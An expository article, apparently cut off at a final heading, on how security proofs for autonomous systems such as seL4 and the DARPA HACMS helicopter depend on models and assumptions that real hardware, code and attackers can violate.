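# Why security guarantees for autonomous systems fail when their models and assumptions are incomplete

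## What a security guarantee says about a real system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts without a person approving each action. Examples include delivery drones, driverless cars and AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them change files or send messages. A security guarantee for such a system is a claim that it will keep a stated property even under attack. The strongest guarantees rest on mathematical proof, but a proof applies to a simplified description of the system, which may leave out what an attacker uses.

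Engineers usually picture a physical autonomous system as a loop. Sensors measure the surroundings, software uses the measurements to make a decision, motors carry it out, and the sensors measure the changed surroundings. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), the report of a workshop series that Ufuk Topcu chaired, says the loop needs sensor signals and motor commands to arrive unmodified and decisions to meet strict time limits. Defences against attack compete with the loop for the same limited power and processing. The surroundings also change, sometimes abruptly, and may include adversaries.

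Security divides into three properties. Confidentiality means that nobody reads information without permission. If a drone is filming a building site, a stranger with a radio receiver cannot watch the video. Integrity means that nobody changes information without permission, so an order to climb reaches the drone's motors as the flight controller issued it. Availability means that the service works when someone needs it, so the steering software still responds in time while an attacker floods the radio link with junk messages. A drone can have one property and lack another, since encryption hides the video but does not prevent jamming. Which property matters most depends on the use. *When is a Verified Program Secure?*, a post from the University of Washington's programming-languages group (UW PLSE), contrasts a messaging app, where confidentiality and integrity come first, with an online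 marketplace, where availability may matter more.

### Models, assumptions and proofs

A model is a simplified description of a system, its environment or its attacker. A model of the drone might treat its flight software as a list of permitted steps, and an eavesdropper as someone who can record every radio message but cannot break the encryption. An assumption is a condition that must hold in the world for a result about the model to apply to the real machine, such as the condition that nobody can break the encryption.

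In a machine-checked proof, people break an argument into logical steps small enough for a program, called a proof assistant, to check each one. The best-known case in computer security is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart and controls their access to memory. In *Correct OS kernel?* (2009), Klein described how his team specified what the kernel does for every input and then proved that its C code always behaves that way. His answer to whether this made seL4 secure was "Not yet, really", because security needs its own definition. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026), a survey of what proof assistants have achieved in the field, lists integrity and control of information flow among the security properties that the project has since defined and proved.

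Barthe also explains unwinding, the standard technique for proving confidentiality, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced. Two states of a system are indistinguishable if an attacker cannot tell them apart. The technique uses two lemmas, which hold under stated side conditions. The first shows that if two indistinguishable states each take a step, the resulting states are also indistinguishable. The second shows that certain single steps leave the system looking the same to the attacker. Applied repeatedly, the lemmas show that two runs that start in indistinguishable states also end in indistinguishable states. A run with one secret key therefore looks the same to the attacker as a run with another. The proof covers runs of any length, whereas tests could not cover them all.

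The guarantee depends heavily on the relation ~, because whoever writes the model uses it to decide what the attacker can tell apart. If a state records the contents of memory but not elapsed time, two runs that differ only in duration count as identical. The theorem is still true, but it does not cover an attacker who can measure how long a run takes.

### The transfer rule

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, wrote down the step from model to machine in symbols. They had surveyed 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. Let w be the real system and e the environment in which it operates. Let m be the model, and x the materials that engineers used at design time, such as training data or calibration logs. The four together form a configuration, u = (w, e, m, x). An abstract guarantee Ĝ is a property of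 the model and its materials, an operational guarantee G is a property of the real system in its environment, and an assumption A is a statement about the whole configuration that could turn out true or false. The rule is:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies". If the model has the property and the assumptions (A) hold, then the real system has the property too. One assumption the survey gives as an example is that the data a machine encounters in operation follow the same statistical distribution as the data engineers used to train and calibrate it. A drone whose makers trained its camera software on summer pictures may violate that assumption over snow.

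When the assumption A is false, the guaranteed property G may still hold, but the proof no longer gives a reason to believe it. Li and colleagues write that guarantees whose assumptions fail "should not be trusted", which is a weaker claim than calling them false. Their definition of an assumption as a necessary condition for a guarantee can mislead here, because the proof needs the assumption but the property may hold without it. For example, a proof that a drone keeps its footage confidential might assume that no stranger handles its memory card. If a stranger picks the card up, the proof no longer applies, but the footage is still safe if the owner happened to encrypt it.

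Whether a model is good enough depends on the property that someone wants to prove with it. *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) examines a proof by Khakpour and colleagues that programs on a family of ARM processors cannot leak information to one another through ordinary instructions. ARM's manual describes some results as "unknown" and allows them to vary from one moment to the next. The formal model treats them as a fixed constant, which almost certainly matches no real chip. Murray and van Oorschot still judged the proof usable, because the manual also forbids unknown values from revealing anything that a program could not obtain otherwise. If the theorem had been that a certain instruction always returns the same value, the same mismatch would have made the proof worthless as evidence.

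A security proof is also useful after a break-in. If the proof about the model is sound but the real system lacks the proven property, some assumption was false, and investigators can look for it.

Li and colleagues excluded research on the security of cyber-physical systems from their survey, and only about 1% of the guarantees they tagged concerned security. Their rule also applies to security claims, where the environment e contains an attacker and A must include a statement of what that attacker can do.

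### What "secure" can mean

Murray and van Oorschot distinguish three meanings of "secure". A secure system may be one that withstands the attacks people actually carry out over some period, all possible attacks, or every attack that is feasible for attackers with specified powers of computation and observation. The owner of a drone mostly wants the first. Many academics prefer the third, which is the only one a proof can address, since a proof needs a description of the attacker. The public tends to understand "secure" in the second sense. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot counted over 8,300 pages on Google that mentioned seL4 together with words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's own FAQ explained why its proofs did not justify such claims.

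The second meaning also appears in expert writing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes using formal verification to confine an AI agent to approved systems and to limit what data can leave them. It says the resulting guarantees hold "under all possible conditions", but they cover only the conditions that the model represents. A workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, which Murray and van Oorschot quote, made a similar claim but qualified it with "up to modeling assumptions".

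The qualification is always needed because a proof and a claim about a real system are different kinds of statement. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, take the distinction from the philosophy of science. A deductive statement, such as a proof, follows from axioms and definitions, and no observation can contradict it. An inductive statement generalises from observations, as "all swans are white" does, and the next observation may overturn it. The claim that a deployed drone keeps its video private is inductive. The discovery of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program flips bits in memory cells it never writes to, did not make any theorem about a verified system false, but it gave people reason to withdraw claims about real machines.

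Checking a proof's assumptions against a real system is worthwhile, but it does not turn the conclusion into a theorem about that system. Whether the system meets the assumptions is an empirical question, and Herley and van Oorschot point out that combining a rigorous deduction with a less rigorous observation never yields a rigorous guarantee.

People who build verified systems largely agree that a security proof about a model does not by itself show that the real system is secure. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) presents a proof that UniSUF, a design for delivering software updates to vehicles, is secure in a formal model, but states that these assurances "do not automatically transfer to a real-world implementation".

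### Three kinds of assumption

Some assumptions are within operators' control because they concern how they configure and deploy the system. Murray and van Oorschot call these environmental assumptions. For example, the proof that seL4 blocks unwanted information flow requires the operator to disable interrupts from hardware devices, so programs must repeatedly check the devices for updates. The operator can verify this setting, but it is a serious restriction, even for those who only need memory kept separate and do not mind a leak through interrupts. A weaker theorem for their case may well be true, but nobody had proved it as of 2018.

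Expectations about what an attacker can see, do and compute are different because the defender cannot enforce them. Murray and van Oorschot treat them separately partly because of what they call moral hazard, the temptation for a researcher to make a failing proof work by assuming a weaker attacker.

Domain hypotheses, the remaining kind, are supposed facts about the world that the operator also does not control, such as that hardware performs to its specification. A drone's operator, for example, can disable its debugging port, must expect that attackers cannot forge the cryptographic signatures on the drone's commands, and has to suppose that the processor computes as its manual describes. Checking the first requires inspection, the second requires a judgement about adversaries that somebody must keep up to date, and the third requires tests or evidence from the manufacturer.

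One common assumption, that the specification expresses what people intended, fits none of the three well. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes a verified access-control system that relies on seL4 for isolation. Its deployment assumptions include correct hardware and an seL4 configuration with unverified boot code and drivers. It also lists the possibility that seL4's specification does not capture the property its users intended. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes the same risk for security software that AI coding agents wrote and a proof tool checked. An agent wrote the specification and a human reviewed it, so there could still be "a correct proof of a wrong specification". In that case, in the terms of the transfer rule, Ĝ holds of the model but does not mean what people take G to mean.

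### What a proof is worth

A proof with this many conditions is still useful because it narrows the search for weaknesses. Klein said that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation", so anyone who wants to attack or defend the properties he listed has to look at what remains. Herley and van Oorschot are much more critical of the language of "provable security", but they also value a formal guarantee because it "concentrates doubt on the assumptions". They cite the Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a method by which two parties agree on a secret key over a public channel. After reports that the US National Security Agency had compromised the exchange, Adrian and colleagues could work out where the implementation weakness might lie because the method depends on a few well-understood assumptions.

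Further proofs can also shorten the list of assumptions. In 2009 Klein's team had to trust the compiler, the program that translates C into machine instructions. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, a further proof now covers the compiled code on some types of processor, so users of those processors need not trust the compiler. About 340 lines of ARM assembly code and 1,200 lines of boot code remain unproved, as do the assumptions about hardware. Verification also exposes bugs, and fixing them improves the system even if the assumptions about hardware turn out to be false. Debugging, a static analysis tool and more than six months of student projects had found 16 bugs in seL4. Verification then found 144 more in the C code, almost all of them serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

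Rival methods also depend on assumptions. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails, supports a claim about the deployed program only if that program never enters a state that the tests missed. Murray and van Oorschot consider that condition extremely unlikely to hold for any substantial program.

Murray and van Oorschot object to how people use the proofs. A proof narrows doubt to its assumptions only for someone who can find and understand them. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told them that he had needed about a week's work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to lecture on it. The model behind Khakpour's proof is about 7,000 lines long, and a reader would have to search it to find how it treats unknown values. For most customers, such assumptions are like the fine print of an insurance policy. Murray and van Oorschot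 expect a proof to keep some value after one assumption from a long list fails, but how to measure that value is an open question. The defence of proof therefore seems sound where the assumptions are listed explicitly and somebody has the job of checking them, but Murray and van Oorschot found that few people outside certification laboratories have a reason to do so.

### Faults and attackers

A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, after which seL4's proofs no longer guarantee how the kernel will behave. Such faults are random, so engineers can estimate their rate and decide whether it is tolerable. That estimate no longer holds if an attacker can cause the failure deliberately. Suppose an assumption about a drone's camera fails for one image in a billion. A drone that processes 100 images a second processes 360,000 in an hour's flight, so it has roughly a 1 in 2,800 chance of encountering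 a bad one. An attacker who discovers what the bad image looks like can print it on a poster, which raises the chance close to one for any drone of that type that flies past.

Bridge-builders also face hostile conditions, but in the usual comparison, as Herley and van Oorschot put it, Nature does not produce new kinds of storm in response to better bridges. Attackers do respond to better defences, and *Assured Autonomy* adds that they need to find only one vulnerability while the defender has many to cover. Klein defends proof on the grounds that it narrows the places where a system can fail, so evaluators know where to spend their effort, but attackers can use a published proof in the same way.

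Herley and van Oorschot do not conclude that security is beyond ordinary empirical methods, since the life sciences study pathogens, which also evolve. But a guarantee needs maintenance even when the system stays the same. On 3 January 2018, news of Spectre, an attack that exploits the way processors run instructions ahead of time, made it unwise to rely on models of processor memory that had looked adequate the day before. The code that people had proved correct with those models had not changed.

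## Stating the claim precisely: an autonomous helicopter

Before engineers can guarantee the security of a real aircraft, they must decide what to promise. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had to make that decision in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which aimed to build vehicle software that resists attack. One HACMS project, which ran from August 2012 to April 2017, worked first on a modified hobby quadcopter and then on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself but carries a safety pilot in tests.

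### Rebuilding the helicopter's software

In 2013 DARPA hired a red team of professional attackers to break into the helicopter as it then stood. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that the attackers gained enough control to crash it or divert it anywhere they chose. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues add in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the break-in took no more than an hour and exploited configuration and memory errors involving third-party components.

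Both aircraft have a mission computer, which exchanges messages with the ground station and runs equipment such as the camera, and a flight computer, which reads the sensors and moves the controls. The helicopter's mission computer originally ran about 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux, with no barriers between components. DARPA's own case study, *HACMS*, reports that the red team moved easily from the mission computer to the flight computer.

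Engineers, most of them from Boeing, rebuilt the mission software in stages. They first put the whole Linux system into a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer, on top of the seL4 microkernel. Klein and colleagues say this step adds no security, but it let the engineers divide the software into partitions, which seL4 keeps apart except for listed communication channels. They then rewrote the most critical parts in Ivory, a programming language that rules out common memory errors, and ran them directly on seL4. The camera software and the data recorder remained largely old code, each in its own Linux virtual machine. An attacker who broke into the camera software could send messages over its channels but could not read or overwrite the memory of the flight-related software.

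### The 2017 flight

For the final test, the red team had much more access than most attackers would. Klein and colleagues write that it had all the code, documentation and external communication, plus root access (full administrative control) inside the camera's virtual machine. The root access simulated a successful attack on the old software. According to DARPA, the red team had already tried for six weeks to break in from outside and failed.

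Rockwell Collins' final report on the project, *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), describes two attacks on the helicopter during a flight from Boeing's site in Mesa, Arizona, on 9 February 2017. In one, the red team had built a malicious maintenance device that plugged into the data recorder's USB socket, posed as a keyboard and typed commands to stow the camera. This ended the mission on the old software, but on the new software the virus stayed in the recorder's partition, where it could affect neither the camera nor the flight. In the other attack, Boeing altered the camera software to report false coordinates, to simulate tampering by a supplier. A separate safeguard kept the helicopter from following those coordinates out of its permitted area.

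The red team found no exploitable vulnerability in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft, and the flight is good evidence that the isolation held against capable attackers. DARPA calls it "mathematically guaranteed" that the attackers would stay in their partition, but in 2017 no finished proof covered the seL4 kernel on the helicopter's mission computer, which had an Intel Core i7 processor. Klein and colleagues list the full chain of seL4 proofs as current only for ARMv7, a different processor family. Rockwell Collins reported that the proof for 64-bit Intel processors still contained open assumptions.

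### Integrity, confidentiality and availability as formal claims

Integrity means that no component changes data that the policy does not let it change. Let the policy P be a list of pairs (c, d), each of which permits component c to change data item d. Let s →c s′ mean that c runs and takes the system from state s to state s′, and let s(d) be the value of d in state s. Integrity requires, for every component, every data item and every state that the system can reach:

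(s →c s′) ∧ s(d) ≠ s′(d) ⇒ (c, d) ∈ P

In words, if a step by c changes d, then the policy permits c to change d. The claim holds whatever c does, including any request it makes to the kernel, so applying it doesn't require knowing what the camera software contains. If that software's only right over other components is to send messages to one of them, it can change only its own data, the receiver's message buffer and the record of whether the receiver is waiting or running. A companion theorem, authority confinement, shows that no component gains more rights than the policy lists. Without this limit, an attacker could acquire new rights and use them to change other components without violating the integrity rule.

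Confidentiality needs a different form, because a leak may be invisible in a single run. Suppose the camera's virtual machine contains the number 7. Nobody can tell from that alone whether the 7 depends on the aircraft's secret key. The way to find out is to run the system again with a different key and see whether the number changes. Noninterference makes this comparison for all pairs of runs. In its simplest form, for a system whose inputs fully determine its behaviour, let in(c, ρ) be everything in run ρ that the policy permits to reach component c, and let out(c, ρ) be everything that c can observe. For every pair of runs ρ and ρ′:

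in(c, ρ) = in(c, ρ′) ⇒ out(c, ρ) = out(c, ρ′)

The unwinding technique proves statements of this form. The version proved for seL4, intransitive noninterference, allows information to pass from one component to another through a permitted intermediary even where the policy forbids a direct flow. The proof does not include timing among the things a component can observe.

The aircraft's radio driver shows why a policy needs permitted channels. The driver handles encrypted messages, which change whenever the key changes, so a rule that the key must not affect the radio would forbid encryption. The policy therefore has to allow the channel from the encryption component to the radio. Noninterference does not protect the key on that channel, so the designers must assume that nobody can work out the key from the encrypted messages.

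Availability means a response within a deadline. If a request arrives at time t, and conditions E hold, the response must come no later than D after it:

request(t) ∧ E ⇒ response(t′) for some t′ with t ≤ t′ ≤ t + D

Rockwell Collins proved a property of this kind about a model of the helicopter's mission software, with D set to 200 milliseconds. Ground stations hold numbered levels of control. Level 3 covers the camera, level 4 adds navigation, and level 5 adds launch and recovery. The property was that if a request for control arrives while the current level is 3, the software accepts it within the deadline. The clock starts when the authentication component passes the request on and stops when the software has recorded the new level and controlling station. The 200 milliseconds therefore exclude both the radio link and the time the helicopter takes to respond to a command.

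Rockwell Collins acknowledged that two of the model's assumptions were false. The model assumed that running tasks never interrupt one another and that a new message overwrites an unread one, but the real software switches between tasks and keeps messages in a queue. The team argued that interruptions would use up little of the margin, because each task in the model needs at most 50 microseconds and the main periodic tasks run only every 100 milliseconds. It had no comparable defence for the missing queue, which its tool could not represent well. As a result, the tool falsely reported that an uploaded route could be lost when a later message overwrote it. The model could also miss a real problem, because a message can wait behind others in a queue and a model without queues cannot show the delay.

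The kernel also adds a delay. Rockwell Collins reported an upper bound of 1 millisecond, but that was for an older ARM processor running at 572 MHz. ARM no longer publishes the timing details needed for such an analysis, so the bound is not guaranteed to hold on the newer chips the project used.

An availability claim must also specify which service it covers. In a demonstration in April 2017, attackers entered the quadcopter's Linux virtual machine over Wi-Fi and started a fork bomb, a program that copies itself until it overwhelms the computer. The virtual machine and its camera software crashed, cutting off the video, but ground control and telemetry continued. The operator restarted the virtual machine within seconds.

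### From isolated components to authenticated commands

Integrity and noninterference concern components and data, but an operator cares about commands. Klein and colleagues wanted to ensure, among other things, that only correctly authenticated commands from the ground station reach the quadcopter's flight computer. They argued for this from the software's layout, in which one component decrypts and authenticates messages and is the only one connected to the driver for the link between the two computers. If seL4 confines communication to the listed channels and this component works correctly, no other command can get through.

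Rockwell Collins automated the argument with Resolute, a tool that searches a model of the software's architecture. Under its basic rule, a component receives only decrypted messages if every connection into it carries sensor data or decrypted messages. A connection carries only decrypted messages if nobody can alter its contents and it starts at the decryption component, or at a component that itself receives only decrypted messages. When the model included a safety controller that could send messages directly to the aircraft, the tool found the bypass and the argument failed.

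The quadcopter had such a bypass in its demonstration flights because a separate hobby radio controller communicated directly with the flight computer as a safety measure. Anyone who claims that this aircraft obeys only authenticated commands must state that the claim excludes that radio. The rule's exception for sensor data also matters because false sensor signals can steer an aircraft without any command.

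Stating a requirement formally can also expose a mistake in the requirement itself. The team tried to prove that the helicopter enters its manual waypoint mode only while the level of control is 4 or 5. A model checker, a program that searches a model's possible behaviours for violations, found a counterexample in which a ground station at level 4 orders the change of mode and then gives up control, which sets the level to 0 before the change is complete. Rockwell Collins suspected an error in the requirement rather than in the software, because the level only needs to be 4 or 5 when the order arrives.

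The team proved that a navigation command reaches the flight-related software only if the level of control is at least 4. But it did not model the list of ground stations allowed to hold each level, so the proof does not show that a station holding a level is allowed to hold it.

### What the guarantee excluded

Cofer and colleagues made two assumptions that excluded whole classes of attack. First, they treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, even one that would destroy the aircraft, because they thought it a mistake to limit in advance what such a user may do with a military vehicle. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an attacker who takes over an authorised user's identity, and they saw no straightforward remedy. Second, they accepted that attackers can always jam the radio or flood the receiver with messages. They therefore required the aircraft to reject unauthorised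 commands in all circumstances, but to execute authorised ones promptly only when no such attack was under way. This division is sensible because onboard software can reject a forged command but can't recover one that jamming has blocked.

Klein and colleagues also assumed that the cryptography was strong and correctly implemented. Engineers wrote the helicopter's cryptographic component in Ivory, which gives assurance that the component will not crash or corrupt memory. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that Ivory does not give high assurance that the component computes the right answer. The argument about authenticated commands therefore depended on a component that nobody had proved correct.

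The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system that had not been formally verified, because the computer's hardware required it. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer stands between the flight computer and the outside world. That reasoning is sound only if attackers have no other way to reach the flight computer. The quadcopter's flight computer ran a verified operating system, eChronos, but its processor had no memory protection, so eChronos could not isolate programs from one another.

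The researchers had proofs about the kernel, its configuration and some of the code that carries messages between components, but no end-to-end theorem for either vehicle. Klein and colleagues write that the connection from these proofs to a security analysis of the whole system remained informal, although they thought an end-to-end theorem was feasible.

Rockwell Collins reported a fault that shows how components that each look correct can fail together. Ivory is meant to prevent buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for a buffer. The Ivory compiler produced a function that filled a 300-byte buffer with zeros, but another code generator had defined the same buffer as 67 bytes. The function overwrote more than 200 bytes of neighbouring memory, including the address the program was due to return to, and the program crashed. Ivory's checks relied on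 all the code coming from Ivory, and nobody had proved that the two tools' definitions agreed.

### When an authenticated aircraft goes to the wrong place

Even a complete proof about the vehicle's software would not settle whether the owner gets what they want. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), set out a scheme for that further step. The requirement R describes what people want to be true in the world. The specification S describes how the machine behaves where it meets the world. Domain knowledge K consists of facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does. Engineers have to show that the requirement follows from the other two together:

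K, S ⊢ R

For the helicopter, let S be "the aircraft executes only authenticated commands" and R be "the aircraft goes only where its owner wants". S alone does not entail R, so K must include at least the assumptions that only people acting for the owner can authenticate a command, that these people order only what the owner wants, and that their commands determine where the aircraft goes. The transfer rule can establish at most S. The statements in K are further assumptions about people and surroundings, and each needs its own evidence.

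HACMS treats every command from an authorised user as legitimate, without evidence about the users. If an attacker steals the key or takes over the ground station with malware, the aircraft still executes only authenticated commands, but it flies wherever the attacker directs it.

In the attack through the camera software, the operator's commands no longer determined where the helicopter went. The helicopter has a mode in which it circles the point its camera is aimed at. In the 2017 test, the operator selected this mode with a genuine command, and the altered camera software then supplied a false point on Sawick Mountain, just outside the permitted area. This did not violate seL4's isolation, because the camera software had permission to supply the point. Klein and colleagues wanted untrusted camera software to have no influence on the quadcopter's flight, but a mode that follows the camera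 gives the software that influence by design.

A geo-fence stopped the helicopter. It compares the aircraft's position and velocity with the edges of a rectangle on the map, and makes the aircraft loiter inside if it is about to cross an edge. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the engineers strengthened S so that a weaker requirement would follow, that the aircraft stays within the rectangle. K must then state that the aircraft's measured position is correct. False camera data could still determine where the helicopter flies inside the rectangle.

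Jamming can also defeat R without violating S. The project required its aircraft to carry out a preset behaviour if the radio link failed. An attacker who jams the link can therefore, without sending any command, make the aircraft carry out that behaviour instead of what its operator currently wants.

### PROVERS and INSPECTA

DARPA has continued this line of work in its PROVERS programme, where the INSPECTA team is applying formal methods to current mission software from Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, September 2025) describes how the team ran RapidEdge, the company's software for coordinating several uncrewed aircraft, on seL4. RapidEdge ran unmodified in a Linux virtual machine and completed a simulated surveillance mission. The processor board was real, while other computers simulated the aircraft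 and their payloads. Those computers also ran two RapidEdge applications that did not fit on a single processor core, because seL4's multicore support was still under development.

The demonstration reached the same stage as the first step of the helicopter's rebuild, which Klein and colleagues say adds no security on its own. Cofer still lists security benefits, including strong isolation and a single interface exposed to attackers. But isolation protects what is outside the virtual machine, and all the RapidEdge software the team had moved to seL4 was inside it. An attacker who got in through the interface would have met no seL4 barrier between the parts of that software.

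The result is more useful as a starting point. The team also has an open platform for small uncrewed aircraft, with several virtual machines, components written in Rust and a system model that includes formal properties. Cofer's plans for RapidEdge include moving it to flight hardware and adding components outside the Linux virtual machine, including a firewall, a guard on network traffic and a monitor for the software's behaviour.

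## Checking the model of the system: hardware, code and tools

The helicopter and RapidEdge both rely on seL4 to isolate software components, so any guarantee about them depends on what the seL4 proofs assume. Those proofs concern a model of the kernel running on a model of a processor. An assessor must find out where the real code, the real processor and the tools that checked the proofs might differ from the models.

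### What the seL4 proofs assume

One of the seL4 project's published assumptions is that the kernel's few hundred lines of assembly code are correct. This code mainly handles entry to and exit from the kernel, where it must save one program's registers and restore another's. If it restored the wrong ones, a program could receive another program's values, even though every theorem about the C code would still hold. The assembly code also manages the translation lookaside buffer, which stores recent translations from the addresses programs use to physical locations in memory. If the kernel took a page of memory away from a program but this code left the old translation in place, the program could keep using the page.

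The boot code puts the kernel into its initial state, and the proofs show that each later step preserves certain properties, called invariants. If the initial state violated an invariant, the proofs' conclusions about later states would not follow. The information-flow proof starts even later. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, who presented it in the paper *seL4*, explain that it applies only after an initial program with complete authority over the machine has created the partitions and destroyed itself. A mistake in that program could leave an unintended channel between two partitions.

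The hardware assumption has the widest reach because every seL4 theorem depends on the processor behaving as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions and without tampering. If the processor sometimes failed to enforce memory permissions, programs could read and change one another's data. The part of this assumption that concerns virtual memory has weaker support than the rest of the proof. Virtual memory gives each program its own view of memory, but it can also affect how the kernel reaches its own data. The seL4 team proved conditions under which this causes no trouble, but people chose those conditions, and the proof assistant cannot detect a missing one.

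Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device such as a network card read and write memory without involving the processor. seL4 protects memory by controlling which addresses programs can use, but this does not restrict DMA devices. The proofs therefore assume that such devices are absent or well behaved. Otherwise, an attacker who controls a network driver could make the card overwrite the kernel, breaking both integrity and confidentiality. The project tells users of DMA devices to verify the drivers formally, a difficult requirement for a drone that must move camera images into memory quickly. Murray and colleagues hoped that IOMMUs, hardware units that limit which memory a device can reach, would eventually relax this requirement.

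The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model includes every path by which information can travel. The seL4 project acknowledges that this assumption is false because the model omits side channels such as timing. The proofs of integrity and functional correctness do not depend on it.

Finally, the proofs assume that the underlying logic is consistent and that the proof assistant checks them correctly. The project considers errors in either far less likely than errors in the assumptions about hardware and low-level code.

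### The exclusive-monitor leak

Toby Murray and his colleagues finished seL4's information-flow proof in November 2012, and their paper warned about a leak that it might miss. If someone moved seL4 to a new processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads, they might forget to make the kernel clear those registers when it switches partitions. A program could then leave a value in one for a program in the next partition to find, and the proof might still succeed.

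Within a month of their writing this, Anna Lyons discovered a leak of this kind on ARMv6, the platform for which the team had verified seL4, according to Murray and van Oorschot. When switching threads, the kernel failed to clear the exclusive monitor, a piece of processor state that helps programs share data safely. The instruction LDREX reads a memory location and sets the monitor. A later STREX instruction writes to the location only if the monitor is still set, and reports whether it succeeded. In principle, one thread could set the monitor or leave it clear, and the next could find out which by attempting a STREX. Each switch could then carry one bit between partitions that the kernel was supposed to isolate.

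The theorem stayed true because the hardware model had no exclusive monitor. Two real states that differ only in the monitor are one state in the model, so the proof did not have to rule out programs behaving differently in them. In terms of the transfer rule, the abstract guarantee Ĝ held, but the assumption A was false because it included the correctness of the hardware model.

The same proof did catch leaks through other hidden state that the kernel read. seL4's abstract specification omits many details of the kernel's memory. When the kernel used an omitted detail to make a choice that programs could see, the specification could describe that choice only as arbitrary. The security property forbids arbitrary choices that programs can see, so the proof failed until the team added the detail to the specification. The kernel never read the exclusive monitor, so the monitor never influenced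 the kernel's choices and no step of the proof failed.

Murray's group responded by using Fox and Myreen's detailed model of the ARM instruction set to try to determine by proof whether ARM processors had other state that the kernel needed to clear. The group completed this work and connected it to the kernel model, but had not published it by 2018. The method can find forgotten state only if Fox and Myreen's model includes it.

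### Rowhammer and Spectre

ARM documents the exclusive monitor, so someone comparing the model with the manual could have noticed that the model omitted it. Rowhammer and Spectre exploit effects that programmers' descriptions of a computer normally leave out.

Formal models usually assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly accesses rows of a memory chip until the electrical disturbance flips bits in nearby rows. If a nearby row contains the kernel's record of who may use which memory, a flipped bit could give the attacker access that the policy forbids. seL4's integrity proof covers every write that a program can cause, but Rowhammer changes data without writing to it.

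Murray and van Oorschot illustrate the assumption behind Spectre with a short piece of C code:

if (i < ARRAY_LEN){ r = a[i]; }

The code copies element i of the array a into r, but only after checking that i is within the array. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data and is divided into sections called sets. One could model this code and prove that it changes only the cache sets that i, r and the array can occupy. On many modern processors, the real code can change other sets too, because the processor predicts that i is in range and fetches a[i] before the check finishes, even when i points past the end of the array. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the new value of r, but the cache remains changed. In a full attack, other instructions that run early use the fetched value to choose another address to read. The attacker then measures which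 data have become quick to read and uses this to work out the fetched value, which the program was never supposed to access.

The false assumption is that cancelled instructions leave no trace that a program can detect. Modellers can add early execution to their models, and Murray and van Oorschot think useful proofs about such code should account for it. They also warn that next year's models may need to include some other exotic processor feature.

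### Time protection in 2026

Attackers can also use the cache to send information deliberately. Suppose malware in a drone's navigation partition is designed to signal to malware in the camera partition. The camera malware fills part of a shared cache with its own data. The navigation malware then either uses that part of the cache, which pushes the camera malware's data out, or leaves it alone. The camera malware then times how long it takes to read its data again, which is longer if the data was pushed out.

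seL4's partition scheduler, which the team added so that it could prove the absence of leaks through stored data, has a timing leak of its own. It gives each partition a fixed slice of time, but the kernel does not respond to interrupts while it handles most requests. A program that makes a request just before its slice ends can delay the start of the next partition.

Researchers at UNSW Sydney want to prove that seL4 can prevent timing leaks through shared processor state, a property they call time protection. Sison explains the principle, which comes from Ge and colleagues, in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*. For each piece of shared state, the kernel must either give every program its own portion or reset the state between programs. After a reset, it must wait until a fixed time so that the next program can't infer anything about the previous one from how long the reset took.

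Common processors lack some of the features a kernel needs to prevent timing leaks. The kernel can divide the larger caches outside a processor core, though only into equal portions in fixed positions. It cannot divide the small caches and buffers inside the core, so it has to reset them. Ge found that the x86 and Arm platforms she tested had no instruction to reset many of these components and sometimes no way to disable them, so the kernel could not close some timing leaks. The x86 processor could not empty its smallest cache without emptying all the others, which takes too long. None of the platforms had a hardware instruction for waiting until a fixed time, although waiting in software worked well in Ge's measurements.

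The UNSW group worked with ETH Zürich on Cheshire, a platform with a RISC-V processor that provides these features. Its fence.t instruction resets all the state inside the core and waits until a set time. Cheshire's large cache has partitions of adjustable size, which the kernel can empty individually. A proof that relies on these features would not apply to the Intel processor in the helicopter's mission computer. Its guarantee would also depend on fence.t resetting everything it should.

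In September 2026, Sison reported in the seL4 Summit talk *Where are we with Time Protection?* that the proof was still unfinished. The original plan was to add a record of every memory address the kernel touches to the abstract specification, since each access can alter the cache. This record changed at more than 125 points where many existing proofs relied on nothing changing. The team fixed some of the resulting breakages, but more than 685 remained. The team now uses a fixed set of addresses for each partition and is trying to prove that references between kernel objects never lead outside that set. At the time of the talk, it was still proving this property for the abstract specification and had yet to extend the result to the C code.

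That work concerns partitions that do not communicate. When one partition writes messages to shared memory that another may only read, the reader's accesses push data out of the cache. The writer can detect this and so receive information in the forbidden direction. Sethu found, in a thesis that Sison summarises, that copying messages between separate buffers closes this leak, with an overhead of roughly 19–34% per page of memory. Trying to clear the cache by loading other data into it had less overhead but still leaked when the buffers were large. The group has turned to Cheshire's adjustable cache and was still adding the fixed waiting time after each flush.

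### Where verified code meets unverified code

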